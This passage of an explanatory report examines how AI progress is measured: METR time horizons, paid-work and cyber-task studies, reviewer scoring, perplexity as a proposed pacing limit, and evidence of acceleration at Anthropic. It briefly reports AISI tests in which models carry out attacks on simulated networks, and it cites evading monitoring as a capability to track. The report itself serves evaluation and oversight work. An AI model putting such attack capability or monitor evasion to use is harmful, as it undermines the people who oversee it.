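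METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but warned that people may build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, and that tasks which are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. Self-driving was the only domain with data from real use, and it had the slowest growth, with a doubling time of about 20 months. This is weak evidence about real work in general, because the data cover only one company's system and its users may switch it on only in conditions they expect it to handle. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the two-to-six-month range applies outside benchmarks.

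On some tasks, length hardly predicted success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model can do 1,000 minutes of work, because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer. METR also counted only the footage needed to answer each question, using 3,000 questions from another benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero.

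METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. On GPQA Diamond, time and difficulty were related for weaker models, but the relationship weakened as the benchmark saturated. The best models did about as well on questions that take a long time as on quick ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably.

### Paid work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested human time as a predictor on a much wider range of work. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and had five of 41 models attempt each example.

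Workers with relevant experience reported how long each example would take and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 means the answer is better than an average worker's. Across more than 60,000 ratings, the models' answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases and 9 in 27%.

Tasks that took people ten times as long were only slightly harder for the models. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowers a success rate of 60% by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08 when they fitted METR's data. In METR's units, 0.27 per tenfold increase is a β of about 0.08, far below the cutoff of 0.25. The relationship between task length and success was not statistically significant in half of the job families, including legal work.

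Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern in METR's data *crashing waves*. Models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length, while much longer tasks stay out of reach. Their own data look more like a *rising tide*, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

With such a flat curve, a doubling time can be very misleading because it makes a modest improvement look large. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. For the same improvement, the researchers calculate that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months. That is 5.6 doublings in 15 months, so the length of task on which models succeed 60% of the time grew from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours.

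Comparing doubling times even leads to the wrong conclusion about which kind of work improved faster. With a β of 0.08 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, the log-odds of success on a given task grew by about 0.36 a year. With METR's average β of 0.6 and its January 2026 doubling time of 4.3 months, they grew by about 1.7 a year. Models therefore improved more than four times as fast on METR's tasks, although their horizon on those tasks took longer to double.

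For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate on tasks of a fixed length. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030. They also write that progress was faster at higher standards of quality, but it was slower by their preferred measure. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time was 1.6 months, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

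It isn't clear why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope (from 1.08 to 0.99). Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, are more deterministic.

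The format probably matters too. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. A job that takes a person a week usually involves finding information, changing files and dealing with other people, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge their format leaves out. Without these, a week-long job may not be much harder to write up than an hour-long one. Their result is good evidence against applying METR's horizons to written office work, but weaker evidence about how models perform when they must carry out the whole job.

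### Machine learning puzzles and cyberattacks

Newer series from machine learning and cybersecurity agree better with METR's doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8, for ten successive leading models on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML. The horizons themselves are much longer than METR's on its January 2026 suite:

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR's horizon | Ratio |
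|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 24 min | 3.5 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 h | 3.6 h | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 h | 5.9 h | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 h | 12.0 h | 3.1 |

The two GPT-4 figures are for versions released three months apart. For the newer models, the WeirdML horizons are three to five times as long.

The author couldn't afford to time people on the WeirdML tasks, and instead asked language models to predict how long a median AI researcher would need to reach scores of 25, 50, 70, 90 and 95% on each task. If language models overestimate the time for long tasks more than for short ones, the true doubling time is longer than 4.8 months. The published intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they don't cover this kind of error.

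The growth was also uneven. The doubling time was about 3.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview (September 2024) and about 6.5 months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a horizon of 6.2 hours for o1-preview.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of tasks in which models find and exploit security weaknesses. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that the time experts take was measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. AISI uses an 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

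In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. Leaving out any single model gives a February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one unusual model can't explain the difference. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over the same period.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but they also reached the top of the suite's difficulty range. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore can't tell whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

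The token limit partly keeps the suite from saturating. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A constant limit keeps the conditions the same for every model, but AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. The limit therefore lowers the newest horizons most and probably makes the trend look slower than it would with a higher limit.

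AISI's harder tests confirm that the two models are very capable. In its cyber ranges, models have to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI can't calculate a time horizon from only two ranges.

### Automatic checks and human reviewers

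Changing how tasks are scored can move a trend even when the tasks and models stay the same. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects whether they would accept such fixes into their code. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing who or what had written them.

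Maintainers don't always agree on what good code is. When METR resubmitted 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, the reviewers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose fixes were approved as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

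Scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), which is strong evidence that the scoring method affects the level of the scores. The gap appeared in all three projects.

The evidence that scoring by maintainers changes the slope is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the projects, maintainers' scores rose faster.

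Maintainers' acceptance rate would rise by fewer percentage points than the test pass rate even if maintainers were equally critical of every model. On the 95 bugs in METR's sample, the share of fixes that passed the tests rose from 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest. If maintainers had accepted half of the passing fixes from each model, the acceptance rate would have risen from 16% to 33%. That is a gain of 17 points instead of 34, although both rates roughly doubled. A slower rise in percentage points therefore doesn't show that models improved less at writing acceptable code.

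The reasons for rejection suggest that models improved in ways the tests couldn't detect. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others only because of their style. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable fixes hardly changed, but many more fixes failed only on quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mainly in code quality.

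The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. So METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's study, where maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 bugs and found a valid fix for only one of them. But if a benchmark has many such tests, a perfect model will score well below 100%, and evaluators may mistake the resulting plateau for a slowdown in progress. METR's November 2026 judgement tasks avoid this problem by relying on human scorers.

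### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it requires neither a task suite nor human completion times. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If it gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

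$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is the natural log of perplexity, and lower is better.

OpenAI's log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that log-perplexity hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A trend line through the losses would have missed nearly all of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the time horizon on METR's suite grew about a hundredfold.

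Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the main reason in a reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

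| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index score than o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

The index depends on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging loss. But METR's results independently support Kaplan's point. In METR's January 2026 tests, o3's horizon was about 24 times as long as GPT-4o's, although the two models had almost the same loss.

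Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit on AI development. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to go below certain loss values until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan replied that developers could change their training to raise the loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

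Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider perplexity easy to game. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, for example, and it would predict ordinary text badly. Gaming is a serious problem for a binding limit but matters less for past trends, because developers had no reason to manipulate their losses before anyone proposed a limit.

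Comparing developers by loss per token is difficult even if they report it honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same 1,000-word text, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. That difference is slightly larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4 to the model that made the breakthroughs in mathematics. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but developers would still have to use the same text.

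A similar change within one company can bend its trend line. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new method produces fewer tokens, it raises the loss per token and hides some of the progress since GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text that the models had not seen in training.

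Loss can't saturate at 100%, but it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki lists the unknown position of this floor among the measure's weaknesses. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

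## Which claims of faster progress hold across measures

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a log scale, and the line bends upward if progress speeds up. A bend is harder to establish than a slope because analysts have to estimate two slopes and the date of the change from the same few models. The two claims of faster progress that matter most in late 2026 are that AI progress in general sped up in 2024 and that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

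### How a breakpoint detector works

Analysts usually look for a bend by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

$$C(t) = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

Here *C* is the capability of the best model at time *t*, and τ is the date of the breakpoint. The slope is *b* before that date and *b* + *d* after it. A program tries many dates for τ, finds the best-fitting lines for each and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if the second slope is at least about twice the first.

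They tested this detector on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. A typical simulation had 600 invented models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty, and each model was scored on a quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the detector found a twofold speed-up within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

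When the simulated data contained no speed-up, the detector still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14 to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Its quick detections and its false alarms probably have the same cause. A few months of data give a very imprecise slope, so the estimated ratio varies widely and soon exceeds two, whether or not anything has changed.

An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up. If you thought there was a one-in-five chance of a speed-up, and the detector caught every real one, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector together with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

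### The 2024 break in the Epoch index

On the real data, the detector placed a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the breakpoint and 0.689 after it. The ratio of about 1.95 is just below the detector's threshold. By Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, these slopes correspond to time horizons doubling every 6.4 and 3.3 months.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on its public index, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines fitted better than one by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, with odds of 5.7 to 1. They also fitted better in about 80% of resampled datasets. The odds are probably somewhat too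 high, because the program could choose the best of 5,000 candidate dates, which gives it more freedom to fit noise than an ordinary parameter would.

The whole analysis uses only 17 frontier models, and progress between them was very uneven. These are six of the 17, with the index values and intervals that Epoch AI published:

| Model | Release | Index | Interval | Points a year since the row above |
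|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | 55 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 13 |

The slope of 8.3 before the break averages a burst in early 2022, a slower year and then a year with almost no progress. Measured only from GPT-4, the index rose by about 1.4 points a year before the break, which would make the speed-up look more than tenfold. But GPT-4's value is uncertain. The June 2023 version has 121.9 points, four fewer than the March version. If the March value were five points too high, the index would have risen 6 points over the following year instead of 1.4.

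The index supports the claim that progress was faster from mid-2024 than in the year after GPT-4. The evidence that it was also faster than in 2021 and 2022 is much weaker, because the intervals for those models are wide. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. This makes sense, because nearly all the remaining data before the break would then come from the slow year after GPT-4.

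### A jump or a faster pace

The estimated date of the break is five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. This counts against the obvious explanation, that reasoning models caused the break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post that finds a similar break in METR's time horizons, raises the same objection and adds that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend.

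The early date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fit requires its two lines to meet. Progress could, for example, have run at 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then continued at 15 points a year. If the second line is extended backwards, the 3-point gap between it and the first closes at 7 points a year, so the lines cross 3/7 of a year before the jump, or about five months earlier, in April. A fit that allows only a bend would tend to put the bend there, even though nothing had changed in April.

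Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves, including one that allows a jump, on four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons on its January 2026 suite, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to early models, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, then added another model to the fit and repeated the process.

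On the first three measures, the best predictions came from separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The researchers note that developers adopted several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so these results can't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

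WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break. But another analyst's time horizons for the same benchmark doubled more slowly after o1-preview, which makes a hidden speed-up less likely.

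OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, showed no speed-up in 2024 either.

### Where the line starts

In METR's January 2026 revision, doubling times are shorter for trends that start later: about 6.5 months for models since 2019, 4.3 since 2023 and 2.9 since 2024. A speed-up would produce this pattern, but the choice of starting point also has a large effect. The table gives the average doubling time between four earlier models and Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. It again assumes a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2.

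| Starting model | Horizon | Doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 187 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 113 days |

Starting the trend eight months later, at the next version of GPT-4, shortens the doubling time by almost a quarter, because the horizon barely changed between the two versions. Starting points from late 2023 onwards all give similar doubling times. On these figures, the horizon grew slowly after GPT-4, then faster, at a roughly steady pace until the end of 2025.

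The date of the break is less certain in METR's data than in the Epoch index. Epoch AI first estimated that it came in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%. In the forum post's analysis, which repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models, the median estimate was late April 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023. A commenter with long experience of such fits had predicted that the date would not be robust.

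Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, growth is still about tenfold a year, though the new tasks make the comparison imprecise.

### How a task suite can create a bend

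A gap in a suite's range of task difficulty can make steady progress look like a pause followed by a jump. Suppose a suite has many tasks under four minutes, many over an hour and none in between, and models reliably pass tasks well below their horizon and fail those well above it. Models with true horizons of 8, 16 and 32 minutes would then all pass every short task and fail every long one. A fit might give all three a horizon of about 15 minutes, the middle of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

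If the true horizon doubles every four months, the chart will show no progress for eight months. The next model, at 64 minutes, begins to pass hour-long tasks, and the horizon appears to quadruple in four months. METR's success curves are shallower than this example assumes, so a model in the middle of a gap passes some tasks above the gap and fails some below it, which reduces the distortion.

The best models crossed most of the flat stretch in METR's suite, between 2 and 30 minutes, in 2024, just when the trend appears to bend. The flat stretch might therefore explain some of the bend. However, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, which they didn't convert into time, show nearly the same trend, and the Epoch index, which was not built on human times, also bends in 2024.

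A suite's ceiling makes progress seem to slow until evaluators add harder tasks, and then all the hidden progress appears at once. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours, and each gets an estimate of "at least 16 hours". If a new suite then measures only the third, the chart will show two flat steps and a fourfold jump.

A trend can accelerate when no developer has changed pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

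Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. A trend line through the best models across all developers can also steepen if a developer that is improving faster overtakes the others.

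### How independent the two instruments are

Agreement between METR's horizons and the Epoch index is limited confirmation because the two share several possible sources of error. They measure many of the same models, and both rely heavily on mathematics or programming tasks that a program can check. The similarity of their levels when the index is converted into hours adds little, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion formula to METR's results and Epoch has since included METR's horizons in the index.

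The effect of shared error is easy to calculate. If two estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them multiplies the uncertainty by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Averaging the two instruments reduces the uncertainty by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for these two instruments.

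Some critics suggest that the 2024 speed-up in both measures may be an artefact of how benchmarks are built. People tend to build them from tasks that current models are starting to solve, and scores on such tasks rise quickly whether or not AI is improving faster in general.

This objection has some force, but it is unlikely that inaccurate human completion times, the flat stretch in METR's suite or a weak link between benchmarks created the whole break. METR and the benchmark builders chose their tasks in different ways, and the two instruments calculate difficulty by unrelated methods, yet both show the break. Their agreement can't rule out a cause that affects all checkable tasks, such as developers training more on them. If that is the cause, the models did improve faster, but mainly at the kind of work in the tests.

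Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both support a speed-up in checkable mathematics and programming during 2024. They agree much less on its size, which Epoch's first analysis put at 85% for the index and 40% for METR's horizons. Neither measure is informative about work that is hard to check, and Epoch cautions that the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

### Rival curves

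If progress has sped up once, a forecaster has to decide whether it will do so again. Jonas Moss compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time on METR's January 2026 data: a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at a steady rate; a quadratic and a power law, which both curve upwards, so the doubling time keeps shrinking; and a curve that levels off. All four predicted passes and failures about equally well, with the same average error to two digits.

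METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit those earlier years badly. Kwa guessed that the straight line and a power law with a slight upward curve would fit best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data from both METR suites. The scores were again very close, so the older data did not help to separate the shapes in this test, although in principle they should. Any single smooth curve fitted the bend around 2024 poorly.

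Recent data can't settle whether progress is speeding up. Over three years of data, a straight line and a curve whose growth rate rises each year by half a doubling per year can stay within a factor of 1.2 of each other. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single horizon, but three years after the data end, the curve is about 27 times as high as the line.

Moss's forecasts diverged in the same way. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. The two curves that bend upward, given equal weight, reached a horizon of 125 years in 2030 or 2031 on average, depending on how one defines an 80% success rate. The straight line reached it about 1.7 years later. The choice between these forecasts depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

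Epoch AI's tests of eight curves are somewhat more informative, because they scored how well each curve predicted later models. The results count against a single straight line since 2023 on three of the four measures. But several upward curves did nearly as well as the two separate lines, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A single past change of pace and a continuing acceleration both remain possible.

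### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The clearest claim of a second speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

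METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Since the earlier period began around the time of the 2024 break, this would be a further doubling on top of that break. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as AI development at twice last year's pace, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

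The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also gives an earlier estimate, from before Anthropic added its latest internal models:

| What was compared | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
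| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index, before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |

The range across analysis choices is wider than the confidence interval, so the result depends at least as much on how METR analysed the data as on chance. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration false, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own series the more trustworthy one.

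Catching up may also explain part of the gap. In Epoch AI's values from December 2025, the best Claude model was four points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 a Claude model led the index. A developer that moves from behind to first place must have improved faster than the frontier, even if the frontier advanced at a constant pace.

Epoch's public index shows no doubling in the rate of progress across the industry. The best score rose from 153 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year if Astra counts as a late-September release. The earlier rate again depends on the starting date. It was about 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, but only 11 to 13 from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro. The recent pace is therefore somewhere between slightly slower and about a third faster. At twice the earlier pace, the best score would have been close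 to 180.

Unreleased models could account for some of the difference. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a one-time jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Such evidence can help distinguish a jump from a faster pace, but outsiders can't test the internal models.

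*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, considers whether Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power, which might make the gain temporary. Its rough estimate of the training compute was close to the industry's long-run trend, though possibly above Anthropic's own. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index. METR had access to the compute data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The public evidence can't rule out inflated benchmarks as easily.

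METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help to produce such an acceleration. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must increase ninefold, the square of three.

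Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold rise in labour, after allowing for other assumptions and for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but self-reports are weak evidence and the calculation is very sensitive to the starting speed-up. If that speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, the same two steps require algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise only about threefold.

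Outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence behind METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material may well strengthen the case, as Mowshowitz believes, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for that. The public evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic much better than it supports the figure of two.

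The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

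METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the measurements alone can't establish whether the company is above or below two.
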